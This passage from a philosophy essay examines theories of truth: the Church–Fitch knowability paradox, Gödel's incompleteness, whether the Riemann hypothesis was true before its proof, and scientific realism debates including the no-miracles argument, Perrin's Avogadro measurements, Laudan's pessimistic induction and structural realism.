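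This supports Neurath and Davidson on one point about justification, since Regnault judged instruments by comparing their readings with other readings, never with the temperature itself. But it also supports Carnap's emphasis on observation, because Regnault could choose the glass and the density of the air but not what the instruments would then show. The agreement of the air thermometers was evidence because they might have disagreed.

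Agreement alone does not make readings true. Water contracts as it warms from 0 to about 4°C, so identical water thermometers would agree with one another while all showing the temperature falling as it rose. Regnault's test can therefore rule out a type of thermometer but cannot prove that one is accurate. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature without reference to any particular substance, and by his definition even air thermometers are very slightly inaccurate.

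A correspondence theorist will say that the air thermometers agreed because they were all responding to the same temperature. A coherence theorist can reply that physicists discovered the faults of water and air thermometers only by using other measurements and theories, and that the true temperature is whatever the most coherent system of these implies. Regnault assumed that a body has only one temperature at a time, and Chang points out that he did not learn this from experiments. The assumption does not decide between the two theories, because a correspondence theorist can regard it as a claim about bodies and a coherence theorist can regard it as a ban on contradictory readings.

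### What would settle the dispute

More measurements of this kind will not settle whether truth is correspondence, because both sides can accept every result. To use the comparison objection against the definition, a critic would have to show that nobody can understand what it means for a belief to match a fact without being able to inspect the match. A critic who showed this could soundly infer that truth is not correspondence from the premise that people can only compare beliefs with beliefs. But if people can understand such a match from simpler cases, as they can understand the claim that two unmeasured trees are the same height, the objection concerns only justification.

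Experiments can help with the dispute about justification, because it depends on how perception works. If observers' existing beliefs completely determined what they see, looking would not be an independent check on those beliefs, and the objection to comparing beliefs with facts would be as serious as its defenders suppose. The arrowhead illusion is evidence that beliefs do not have this much influence, since knowing that the lines are equal in length does not make them look equal. It does not settle the philosophical disagreement between Davidson and McDowell over whether seeing two spires can itself be a reason to believe that there are two, or is a reason only if one also believes that one's eyes are working.

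## Whether a statement can be true though nobody could establish it

Suppose that no manuscript, letter or diary shows how many sentences Jane Austen wrote on 17 November 1807. Nobody can now watch her write and count them, the way a visitor can count a cathedral's spires. If one answer is nevertheless true, its truth does not depend on any method people still have for finding it.

### Facts that left no trace

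Realists use lost facts of this kind in what philosophers call the transcendence objection to coherence theories:

1. Austen wrote some definite number of sentences that day, perhaps none.
2. So one statement of the form "Austen wrote exactly n sentences that day" is true.
3. No statement of this form coheres with any set of beliefs that people hold or ever will hold.
4. So at least one statement is true although it coheres with nobody's beliefs.

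Other facts are out of reach because they concern events too far away. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so light that leaves a sufficiently distant galaxy today will never reach the Earth. If a star explodes there this afternoon, no telescope here will ever record it. Cosmologists call the boundary of the region whose light can still reach us an event horizon, and its position depends on where the observer is. A star just inside our horizon may be exactly like one just outside it. It would be strange if "this star is exploding" could be true only of the nearer one.

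According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherence, coherence theorists answer that the objection begs the question by assuming that truth can go beyond what coheres with beliefs. They have arguments that it cannot, and critics should answer them.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because step 1 is a claim about Austen that coherence theorists also believe. Our beliefs about how people write entail that she wrote no sentences, or one, or two, and so on up to some number that no writer could exceed in a day. This long "or" statement is therefore true on the coherence theory, but none of its parts is true, because none coheres with our beliefs. A coherence theorist can accept this, but must then give up the rule that an "or" statement is true only if one of its parts is. Some logicians give up the same rule for vague words such as "heap", where it may be unclear how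 many grains are enough, but "ten" is not vague in that way.

Theories that tie truth to what a well-placed observer would believe, as Wright's principle does, can allow for such facts, because astronomers in the distant galaxy could watch the star explode. Lost facts therefore count most heavily against theories that tie truth to what people can find out here and now. To refute theories of the first kind, a realist needs a truth that no possible observer could know.

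### The Church–Fitch proof

In 1945, the American logician Alonzo Church described a way to construct truths that nobody could establish, in an anonymous referee's report on a paper by Frederic Fitch. Fitch published the proof in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), nobody identified Church as the referee until 2005. Fitch saw no paradox in the proof and used it to protect a definition of value from counterexamples. In 1976, W. D. Hart and Colin McGinn used it to argue against the view that every truth can be known.

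In the proof, Kp means "somebody at some time knows that p". The signs ◇ and □ mean "it is possible that" and "it is necessary that", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", → means "if ... then", and ∀p means "for every proposition p". The proof uses five principles:

- A: whoever knows "p and q" knows p and knows q.
- B: people can know only what is true.
- C: whatever logic can prove is necessary.
- D: if something is necessarily not so, it is not possible.
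- E: if it is not the case that not-p, then p.

| Line | In symbols | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∀p(p → ◇Kp) | For every truth, somebody could know it | Assumption |
| 2 | p ∧ ¬Kp | p is true and nobody ever knows it | Assumption |
| 3 | (p ∧ ¬Kp) → ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | If line 2 is true, somebody could know it | Line 1, applied to line 2 |
| 4 | ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Somebody could know line 2 | Lines 2 and 3 |
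| 5 | K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Somebody knows line 2 | Supposed, to see what follows |
| 6 | Kp ∧ K¬Kp | Somebody knows p and knows that nobody ever knows p | A |
| 7 | Kp ∧ ¬Kp | Somebody knows p and nobody ever knows p | B |
| 8 | ¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Nobody knows line 2 | Line 5 led to a contradiction |
| 9 | □¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Necessarily, nobody knows line 2 | C |
| 10 | ¬◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Nobody could know line 2 | D |
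| 11 | ¬(p ∧ ¬Kp) | It is not the case that p is true and nobody ever knows it | Line 10 contradicts line 4, so line 2 is false |
| 12 | p → Kp | If p is true, somebody at some time knows it | E |
| 13 | ∀p(p → Kp) | For every truth, somebody at some time knows it | p could be any proposition |

Suppose there are exactly 31 books on a desk at noon and nobody ever knows how many there are. Anyone in the room could have found out by counting them. But nobody could know both that there are 31 books and that nobody ever knows this, because knowing the first would make the second false. So if every truth can be known, someone must at some time know how many books were on the desk.

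There are plainly truths that nobody ever knows, so the proof refutes line 1 unless one of the principles fails. The British philosopher Timothy Williamson says this embarrasses certain philosophical theories but is not a paradox, because common sense never held that every truth can be known. Others find it suspicious that such a short proof can remove the difference between "somebody could know it" and "somebody knows it".

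The proof does not show that the Austen sentence is unknowable. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, calls a statement unknowable if logic rules out its being both true and believed. In the standard logics that Yamada examines, every such statement is equivalent to one of the form "p, and this person does not believe that p". "Austen wrote ten sentences" does not have that form, so if nobody can establish it, the reason is that the written evidence was lost or destroyed.

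### Changing the logic

Williamson suggested in 1982 that the proof gives believers in line 1 a reason to adopt intuitionist logic, which rejects principle E. Intuitionists can accept everything up to line 11 without accepting line 12. They then hold that no truth is unknown, but they can also say that not every truth is known, since these claims contradict each other only in classical logic.

Line 11 still commits them, even in intuitionist logic, to the claim that if nobody ever knows that p, then p is not the case. This is reasonable in mathematics if truth there requires a proof, but not about 1807, because the burning of a page is no evidence of how many sentences were on it.

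Philip Percival sharpened the difficulty in 1990. Applied to the Austen sentence, his argument is that if nobody ever knows that she wrote ten sentences, then she did not write ten, and if nobody ever knows that she did *not* write ten, then it is not the case that she did not. These conclusions contradict each other, so an intuitionist who accepts line 1 cannot consistently say that the question will never be decided. The intuitionist can say only that not every question gets decided, without saying of any particular one that it never will be. A theory of truth should not rule out that people will never know either way, although historians should be cautious about predicting this, since a lost page may turn up.

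Sergei Artemov and Tudor Protopopescu accept even line 12, as *Intuitionistic and Constructive Modal Logics for Classical Modal Logicians* (2026) explains. They read Kp roughly as "it has been verified that p has a proof". For an intuitionist, every truth has a proof, and a proof is a verification, so every truth is verified. The conclusion is therefore harmless, but only if being true already means having a proof.

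### Restricting which truths must be knowable

In 1997, Neil Tennant proposed avoiding classical objections by narrowing line 1 to require only that "Cartesian" truths be knowable, meaning those that somebody could know without contradiction. Line 2 is not Cartesian, so line 3 no longer follows. Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig objected that the only reason for this restriction is to avoid the paradox. Tennant answered that the real dispute with realists is about whether a subject matter, such as the distant past, can make a truth unknowable, and that the proof does not address this question. His answer is good, since the unknowable truths in the proof are all of one peculiar kind.

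Williamson tried to get around the restriction with an example about Roman pottery. Suppose that there is a fragment of pottery at a certain spot and nobody ever knows it. Let n be the number of books actually on Williamson's desk:

1. Consider "There is a fragment there, and if anybody ever knows that there is, n is even". It is true, because in classical logic an "if ... then" statement is true when its first part is false.
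2. Knowing this statement does not seem contradictory, so by Tennant's principle somebody could know it.
3. Anybody who knew it would know that there is a fragment, so n would be even.
4. So n could be even. But a particular number, such as 13, is even in every possible situation or in none. So n is even.
5. The same argument with "odd" in place of "even" proves that n is odd.

Tennant replied that one of the two statements is not Cartesian. If n is 13, for example, knowing the "even" version implies that 13 is even, which is impossible. This reply saves the principle if truths of arithmetic count as logic, but people may then have to count the books before they can tell which statements the principle covers.

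Dummett's restriction, from 2001, is stricter. Only "basic" statements must be knowable, and the truth of compound ones depends on their parts, so "p and q" is true if p is true and q is true. Line 2 is a compound and is therefore exempt. The cost is that the principle no longer says anything directly about many compounds that people can easily know. There is also doubt about whether "somebody knows that p" is basic. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno showed in 2002 that if it is, and if whoever knows something also knows that they know it, the paradox can return. Their argument reads "somebody could know that p" in such a way that it implies p:

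1. p is a basic truth, so somebody could know that p.
2. Whoever knew that p would know that they knew it, so somebody could know that somebody knows that p.
3. So somebody does know that p.

The newest restriction limits what may replace "p" in line 1. Fan (2026), in *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, argues that the principle should cover only "graspable" propositions, those a finite thinker can hold as candidates for knowledge. People can understand "p and nobody knows p", and even believe it, but nobody can treat it as something they might come to know. Joining two graspable propositions with "and" can therefore produce an ungraspable one. In Fan's model, which has three possible states, somebody could know every truth the principle covers, although one of those truths is unknown. This proves that the restricted principle does not lead to line 13.

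Fan also writes that a proposition about a past event that left no recoverable trace is graspable but not knowable. If any such proposition is true, then some graspable truth is unknowable, and Fan's own version of line 1 is false. The same kind of example tests Tennant's and Dummett's versions, because the Austen sentence is Cartesian and is at least as good a candidate for a basic statement as most reports of the past. These philosophers can block the Church–Fitch proof, but they still have to explain how anybody could know a fact that left no recoverable trace.

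### Knowing about one situation from another

In 1985, Dorothy Edgington distinguished the situation in which somebody knows something from the situation that the knowledge is about. A spectator at a card game may know that John has the best hand and that none of the players knows it. Similarly, somebody in a different possible situation might know that, in the *actual* situation, there are 31 books on the desk and nobody ever knows it. Edgington therefore required only that if p is actually true, somebody in some possible situation knows that p is actually true.

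The problem with Edgington's principle is that somebody who does not exist must have thoughts about our situation in particular. Williamson asked how this could happen. If such a person thought "actually, there are 31 books", the word "actually" would pick out that person's own situation, and nothing we do could affect that situation. Goodsell, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri (2024), in *Unknowable Truths*, add that on one standard definition of "actually", every truth of the form "actually p" is the same trivial proposition, so the principle would require only that somebody could know something trivial.

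In 2010 Edgington replied that the possible knower may share the relevant history with us. This works well for the Austen example. We can imagine events going exactly as they did until Austen put down her pen, after which a visitor counts the sentences, so the visitor is thinking about the very page she wrote. But the visitor counts ten only because the page already has ten sentences. A realist can therefore accept that this visitor was possible and still say that the sentences, not the count, make the statement true.

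### A proof that does not split conjunctions

Church himself doubted principle A. He wrote in his report that somebody might believe "p and q" without concluding that p, since "it is an empirical fact that there are fools". Williamson noted that sensible people may also fail to draw the conclusion if they are distracted or die first. Goodsell and colleagues agree that this is a serious objection to the original proof, and have constructed a new proof that avoids principle A.

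Let W be a true proposition that settles everything, so that in any possible situation in which W is true, all things are as they actually are. Let D be "Nobody ever knows anything, and the mass of the Sun is exactly x kilograms", for some number x. The argument runs:

1. "D or W" is true, because W is true.
2. If every truth can be known, there is a possible situation in which somebody knows "D or W".
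3. In that situation "D or W" is true, since people can know only what is true. But D is false there, because somebody knows something. So W is true there.
4. Where W is true, everything is as it actually is. So somebody actually knows "D or W" at some time.

Each value of x gives a different proposition "D or W", and nobody will ever think of most of them. Intuitionists can avoid the last step, but must still accept that, for every x, "D or W" is not unknown. In 2009 Dummett suggested reading "not A" as "we could never, even in principle, be in a position to assert A". Goodsell and colleagues reply that on this reading we could acceptably say that there is no rock that nobody ever thinks of, because anyone who tried to give a counterexample would have to think of the rock. Yet there are surely countless rocks deep underground that nobody ever thinks of.

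The example of the rocks is convincing, but the proof depends on W. Someone who doubts that every question has an answer may also doubt that any one proposition settles them all. Dummett's restriction to basic statements also blocks step 2, because "D or W" is a compound statement.

### Truth and proof in mathematics

Mathematics is the best subject for the view that truth requires a possible proof, because lost evidence and distance do not put theorems out of reach. The obvious objection comes from the first incompleteness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, in which a computer could check every proof. J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 version states that if such a system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a computer could list, then there is a sentence of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor disprove.

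Gödel gave every sentence and every proof a code number, so that "the system has a proof of this sentence" became a claim about numbers. He then constructed a sentence, G, that is true if and only if the system has no proof of G:

1. Suppose that the system proves G.
2. Checking a proof is only calculation, so the system can also prove that there is a proof of G.
3. But that amounts to proving "not G", so the system is inconsistent.
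4. So if the system is consistent, it has no proof of G, and G is therefore true.

Truth in arithmetic is therefore not the same as provability in any one consistent system of this kind. This does not show that some truths have no proof at all. Mathematicians can prove G in a stronger system, for example by adding the axiom that the original system is consistent, although the stronger system will have an unprovable sentence of its own. The argument gives a reason to believe G only to somebody who has reason to think the system consistent. The theorem also does not apply to every system, since the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication has axioms that prove or disprove every statement in its language.

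Intuitionists can accept Gödel's incompleteness theorems, because they never identified truth with provability in a fixed system. Gödel argued in a 1951 lecture that either no machine can match the human mind in mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human could ever solve. He did not prove which of the two is true.

The continuum hypothesis raises a different difficulty. Georg Cantor proposed in 1878 that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel later showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot disprove this, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it either. A new axiom could decide the matter, but mathematicians would need a reason to believe it.

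Philosophers disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis has a determinate truth value. In a 2020 survey, 37.7% of those who answered accepted or leaned toward the view that it does, 28.7% favoured the view that it does not, and the rest gave other answers. Those who think it indeterminate can say that the axioms describe many different universes of sets, and that the hypothesis is true in some and false in others. On this view, the hypothesis is indeterminate because "all sets" does not refer to a single universe, not because truth depends on a method. Austen's desk is different, because there was only one, and anybody who had stood beside it would have known what to count.

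### Was the Riemann hypothesis true in 1859?

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann put forward a hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the function's "non-trivial" zeros lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI system, Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

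The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several checking programs had accepted it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that separate checks gave the same result and that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

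A realist will say that the Riemann hypothesis was just as true in 1859. Mathematicians can restate it as the claim that every whole number passes a certain test, which can be carried out by calculation. If the hypothesis had been false, some number would have failed, and a long enough calculation would have found it. The calculation would have given the same results in 1859 as it would today.

Intuitionists have two possible answers. One is that a mathematical statement becomes true when somebody proves it, so the hypothesis was neither true nor false in 1859. But the primes did not start to follow a new pattern in November 2026, and this answer makes it hard to say what Alpöge and Claude discovered. The other answer, which the Swedish logician Dag Prawitz defended, is that a statement is true if a proof of it exists, whether or not anybody has found it. The hypothesis was then true in 1859,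 because the same reasoning would have been a proof then too.

Dummett resisted this second answer. If there is always a definite fact about whether an undiscovered proof exists, that fact seems independent of what anybody can establish, which would bring intuitionists back to realism. Dean and Kurokawa connect this dispute with the Church–Fitch proof in *From the Knowability Paradox to the existence of proofs*. Recent technical work in Barenbaum's *Verifiers and Generators* (2026) makes Prawitz's view easier to understand. There, evidence for "if A, then B" is a computable function that turns any evidence for A into evidence for B, and a number identifies each such function. It is hard to see why a number should come into existence only when somebody thinks of it.

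Prawitz's answer is the better one, but the Riemann hypothesis cannot decide between it and realism. A machine that generated every possible Lean text in order of length would eventually have reached a proof, though nobody in 1859 could have known that the search would end. The hypothesis was therefore true independently of every method that people then had, but not in the absence of any possible method. (A strict intuitionist may also want a different proof, because one of Lean's three axioms is the axiom of choice, which implies that every statement is either true or false.)

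### What would settle the question

Nobody can settle this question by identifying a true statement that nobody could know to be true. As the Church–Fitch proof shows, knowing that a statement was such an example would require knowing that it was true, which would disqualify it. A similar obstacle arises in mathematics. Some claims, such as the Riemann hypothesis, are equivalent to saying that every positive whole number passes a test that can be carried out by calculation. If such a claim were false, checking the numbers in turn would eventually refute it, so a proof that no method could refute it would also prove the claim.

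Realists must argue from a general claim, such as that Austen wrote some number of sentences, to the conclusion that one particular answer is true although nobody can say which. The dispute is over whether this inference is sound. Coherence theorists reject it because they allow an "or" statement to be true when none of its parts is true. Intuitionists accept it only if there is, or was, a method for finding the right answer.

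The main case against the realist's step is Dummett's argument about meaning. If that argument fails, the ordinary reasons for thinking that she wrote some number are also reasons for thinking that one of the answers is true. Even if the argument succeeded, it would not be enough to restore the unrestricted claim that every truth can be known, because the uncounted books would still be a counterexample in classical logic. For the continuum hypothesis, the realist would also need a reason to think that "all sets" refers to one definite totality.

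## Whether the success of science shows that its theories are true

Nobody can see a neutron with the naked eye. Physicists believe in neutrons because theories that include them predict what instruments will show. Scientific realists think this is a good reason, and hold that successful theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) divides realism into three commitments: there is a world independent of our theories, successful theories are approximately true by corresponding to it, and scientists have good grounds for believing those theories. Most of the dispute is about the third commitment.

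### The no-miracles argument

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart argued in the 1960s that if there were no electrons, it would take "innumerable lucky accidents" for cloud chambers and other instruments to behave as if there were. Putnam, then still a realist, wrote in 1975 that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle".

Some successes are no surprise on any view. Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, imagines a scientist who suspects that one quantity, P, depends on another, Q, in a straight line. She finds that P is 3 when Q is 0 and 10 when Q is 1, and concludes that P = 7Q + 3. Her formula gives both measured values correctly, but only because she built it from them. If P also turns out to be 17 when Q is 2, she has made a novel prediction, meaning one of a fact that she did not use to construct the formula. The argument is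 strongest when it relies on novel predictions alone:

1. A theory about unobservable things yields a surprising novel prediction, and the prediction comes true.
2. If those things exist and behave roughly as the theory describes, this success is what we should expect.
3. No other available explanation of the success is as good.
4. It is reasonable to believe the best available explanation of a fact.
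5. So it is reasonable to believe that those things exist and behave roughly as the theory describes.

Musgrave adds the fourth step to make the argument valid. People routinely rely on this step. For example, someone who hears scratching in the wall and keeps losing cheese may reasonably believe there is a mouse, even if there turns out not to be one.

We cannot explain a theory's success by calling the theory useful instead of true. It is useful here because its predictions come true, and that is what we want to explain. Saying that observable things behave *as if* the theory were true does not help either. Musgrave points out that rain explains why the streets are wet, but "everything looks as if it has rained" does not. The explanation has to appeal to what electrons are like, independently of any prediction about them, and a correspondence theorist says that this is also what makes the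 theory true.

Musgrave acknowledges that the argument assumes that truth is more than agreement with observation. It therefore cannot convince someone who defines truth as such agreement. But a deflationist can accept every step. Electrons explain the tracks in a cloud chamber, just as the coach explained why the traveller reached Bath, and neither explanation needs the word "true". So the argument gives a reason to believe in electrons and a reason not to equate truth with usefulness, but it does not favour correspondence over deflationism.

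### Many routes to one number

The best case for the argument is the work that convinced physicists and chemists of the existence of molecules. Perrin (1916), in *Atoms*, collected thirteen values for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole, which was a matter for measurement until 2019. They range from 60 to 75 × 10²², and today's fixed value is about 60.2 × 10²². Some of them are:

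| What physicists studied | Avogadro's number, × 10²² |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| How grains suspended in a liquid thin out with height | 68.3 |
| Spectrum of the light from a hot black body | 64 |
| Electric charges on tiny spheres in a gas | 68 |
| Helium produced by radioactive substances | 64 |
| Rate at which radium disappears | 71 |

The helium method shows how such a calculation works. Radium shoots out helium atoms, and physicists could count them because each one makes a flash on a phosphorescent screen or a jerk in an electrometer. A gram of radium emits 3.4 × 10¹⁰ of them a second. Other experimenters collected the gas and found that a gram of radium produces 39 cubic millimetres of helium a year. A mole of any gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, or 22,400,000 cubic millimetres, so:

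- atoms emitted in a year: 3.4 × 10¹⁰ × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 1.07 × 10¹⁸
- years' production in a mole: 22,400,000 ÷ 39 ≈ 574,000
- atoms in a mole: 1.07 × 10¹⁸ × 574,000 ≈ 62 × 10²²

A similar experiment with polonium gave 65 × 10²².

Measuring the viscosity of a gas involves no radium, flashes or screen. If there were no molecules, there would have been no reason to expect the figure that physicists calculated from viscosity to match the one from helium. It could have been a thousand times larger. Bridgman's view, strictly applied, implies that the physicists had measured thirteen different quantities, and it leaves the agreement unexplained. The simplest explanation is that a mole contains a definite number of molecules and that all the methods measure it. No one method can have created that number, because physicists can find it using only the others.

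A rough calculation shows how strong such evidence can be. Suppose there are five unrelated methods and that, without molecules, each of the last four would have a one in ten chance of giving a result near the first. All four would do so by luck once in 10,000 times. If there are molecules and the methods are sound, agreement is close to certain, which makes it about 10,000 times more probable than if there are none.

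Some of Perrin's thirteen methods were related, however. Three of the values from radioactivity depend on the same count of helium atoms, so a mistake in that count would have shifted all three together. Eleven of the thirteen values are also higher than today's. The agreement was therefore much better evidence that Avogadro's number exists than evidence for its exact value.

In *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism*, Frost-Arnold objects that scientists usually reject an explanation that neither predicts anything new nor connects separate facts, and that realism does neither when it is used to explain why science succeeds. This objection is fair against the general claim that science works because its theories are true, but it doesn't apply to the claim that molecules exist, which connects viscosity with radioactivity. The no-miracles argument is more convincing when it concerns particular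 things, such as molecules, than when it concerns science as a whole.

### A correct prediction from an ether that does not exist

In 1818 the French engineer Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a competition held by the Academy of Sciences in Paris. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, believed that light consists of particles. He worked out that if Fresnel was right, there should be a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small round disc. All points on the disc's edge are equally far from that centre, so waves passing the edge would arrive there in step and reinforce one another. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago tried the experiment and found the spot.

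Fresnel also derived equations for how much light a surface reflects. For light polarised at right angles to the plane in which the ray bends, the reflected fraction is

*sin²(i − r) ÷ sin²(i + r)*

where i is the angle of the incoming ray and r the angle of the ray inside the material, both measured from the perpendicular. If light strikes ordinary glass at 45 degrees, r is about 28 degrees, and the glass reflects about 9% of the light. Physicists still use this equation.

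But Fresnel thought the waves were vibrations in an ether, a mechanical substance filling all space, and there is no ether. The American philosopher Larry Laudan made this case central to his attack on realism in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). He notes that James Clerk Maxwell, who explained light as an electromagnetic wave, thought the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Even Perrin, in the preface to the book that made the case for atoms, pictured a universe filled with "a continuous ether".

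### Laudan's list

Laudan named a dozen once-successful theories whose central terms, we now think, refer to nothing. Besides the ether theories, they include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston in chemistry, and caloric, the supposed fluid of heat. He guessed that for every successful past theory whose terms do refer, there are half a dozen whose terms do not. Philosophers have drawn from this the "pessimistic induction" that, since most successful theories of the past were false and ours are like them, ours are probably false too.

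Laudan also gave examples of theories that were right about what exists but predicted badly. The idea that continents move, for instance, was unsuccessful for some thirty years before geologists adopted a modified version in the 1960s.

Laudan's list is less damaging to realism than it looks, because many of its theories mainly explained facts that their authors already knew. The theory of the four humours, for example, made no new prediction comparable to that of the bright spot. Musgrave adds that the theories on the list were only partly successful, while truth is meant to explain complete success. But that would leave realists explaining almost nothing, since nearly every theory has failed somewhere. Musgrave therefore proposes explaining partial success by partial truth.

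A novel prediction can also succeed by luck. In metals, the ratio of thermal to electrical conductivity, divided by the temperature, is nearly the same for every metal, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ in the usual units. In 1900 the physicist Paul Drude explained this by treating the electrons in a metal as a gas of tiny balls. A correct calculation from his theory gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, which is close given how little was then known about electrons. (Drude himself got 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ because of a mistake that doubled the result.) Pizzochero (2025), in *Two Wrongs Make One Right*, explains that the result depends on the square of the electrons' speed multiplied by their heat capacity. Drude's value for the squared speed was about 100 times too small, and his value for the heat capacity was about 100 times too large. Correcting only one of these errors would have thrown the prediction off by a factor of about 100,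 so a theory can become truer and predict less well.

Musgrave allows for lucky accidents, and one such accident does not make luck a good explanation for the agreement of thirteen values. Still, Drude's contemporaries could not have known that they were looking at a coincidence.

### Theories nobody has thought of

The no-miracles argument compares a theory only with the alternatives available to scientists. The American philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that this is its main weakness. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence just as well and that later scientists accepted. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, assumed that every wave needs a medium, and did not seriously consider a field that exists without one. If such failures are typical, the best explanation we have may only be the best of several false ones.

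A more abstract form of this worry, known as underdetermination, arises when two theories agree about everything observable but disagree about the rest. Newton believed in absolute space. His laws predict the same motions whether the solar system is at rest in that space or drifting through it at a constant speed, so no experiment based on them could show which is true. Realists can answer that they never had a good reason to believe in absolute rest, and that the two versions agree on everything else. Philosophers can also invent rival theories at will, on the model of Philip Gosse's nineteenth-century claim that God made the world with the fossils already in place. Musgrave concedes that no geological evidence counts against Gosse, but rejects the idea because it explains the fossils so badly.

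Stanford's argument is more serious than one based on invented rivals, which worry few scientists, because its rivals were real theories that scientists later believed on good evidence. The argument is weaker against Perrin's result, since a new theory would also have to explain why thirteen measurements gave nearly the same number of molecules.

### The base-rate objection

In 2000 the philosopher Colin Howson argued that the no-miracles argument rests on a well-known error in probability. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, illustrates the error with a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among a thousand people, there will be one correct positive result and about fifty false ones, so someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill.

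Success may be a similar test for truth. Suppose that scientists try out 1,000 theories, of which 10 are approximately true, and that the true ones always succeed while the false ones succeed 5% of the time:

| | Succeed | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately true | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| False | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

With T for "the theory is approximately true" and S for "the theory succeeds", Bayes's theorem gives:

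*P(T given S) = (1 × 0.01) ÷ (1 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.17*

A successful theory would then have only a 17% chance of being approximately true, even though false theories rarely succeed. The realist needs to know how common true theories were to begin with, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann replied in 2018 that the success rate of a whole field gives some information about this. If 300 of a field's 1,000 theories succeed, and false theories succeed at most 5% of the time, no more than 50 of the successes can come from false theories. At least 250 of the 300 successful theories, or 83%, must then be approximately true.

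Florian Boge objected in 2020 that theories in the same field often contradict one another. If the 1,000 theories fall into ten equal groups, and no theory in one group is compatible with any theory in another, then at most 100 of them can be approximately true. At least 200 of the successes must therefore come from the 900 or more false theories. Nyström accepts the arithmetic but answers that it refutes a different assumption, that false theories succeed only 5% of the time. If most of the 300 successful theories are false, the rate must be far higher.

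I think Nyström is right, and that the base-rate objection therefore leads back to Laudan's list, because both depend on how often false theories succeed. Golemon (2026), in *An Inductive No-Miracles Argument*, proposes a version that uses only probabilities and no premise about explanation, but a sceptic can still ask where the probabilities come from. Very strong evidence can also outweigh a low initial probability. If someone first put the odds against molecules at 1,000 to 1, agreement that is 10,000 times more probable if there are molecules than if there are not would change the odds to 10 to 1 in favour of molecules.

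### Keeping the parts that did the work

Most realists now believe only selected parts of successful theories. In the philosopher Stathis Psillos's version of this view, these are the parts that scientists needed to derive the successful predictions. Musgrave's example is Ptolemy's astronomy. Ptolemy explained why Mars sometimes seems to move backwards by giving it a small extra circle, an epicycle, with a period tied to the year. In fact, Mars seems to move backwards when the Earth, which circles the Sun once a year, overtakes it. Ptolemy was wrong about what moves, but his predictions about Mars depended only on how the Earth, the Sun and Mars move relative to one another, which he had right.

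Drude's success can be divided in the same way, although Pizzochero doubts that realists can save much of it. Drude assumed that the same electrons carry both heat and electric current, and the modern theory keeps this assumption. The number of electrons and the time between their collisions vary from metal to metal, but because of this assumption they cancel out of the ratio. So a true part of the theory helps explain why metals have such similar ratios, and only the size of the predicted number was luck.

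Laudan had anticipated this strategy. Realists used to say that evidence for a theory supports all its claims, including the deepest. If a test supports only the claims that produced the prediction, the deepest ones may be those that get no support. Fresnel and Maxwell would surely have counted the ether among the claims that produced their predictions. Realists today leave it out, but they already know that physicists abandoned it.

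### Structural realism

In 1989 Worrall proposed structural realism, an idea that goes back to Henri Poincaré, as a principled way of choosing what to believe. On this view, we can learn from science how things are related but not what they are. Worrall took up Laudan's ether example in *How to Remain (Reasonably) Optimistic*. Fresnel was wrong about what vibrates, but *Against All Likelihood* (2026) recounts that his reflection equations also follow from Maxwell's theory, so he was right about a structure that his ether and the electromagnetic field have in common. *Cosmology as Representation* (2026) applies the same idea to models of the universe, arguing that such a model succeeds because it captures real structure, even if the objects in it do not exist as described.

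Arnold Sommerfeld's work on the hydrogen spectrum is a stranger case, but it also seems to fit. In 1916 he derived a very accurate formula for fine details in the spectrum by assuming that electrons move in ellipses. In 1928 Paul Dirac's theory gave the same formula without ellipses but with spin, a property of electrons that was unknown in 1916. Many physicists have called this a coincidence. Peter Vickers argued in 2020 that Sommerfeld's mathematics contained just enough of the right structure, and that the structure it lacked makes no difference to this formula.

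It is hard to say when two theories have the same structure. *From Grounding to Stabilisation* (2026) criticises structural realism for having no precise criterion, and suggests looking for what stays fixed as scientists extend a theory to new conditions. Newton's account of gravity, for instance, survives in Einstein's as a good approximation for weak gravity and slow speeds. This approach works for equations that survive more or less intact, but Drude's equations did not.

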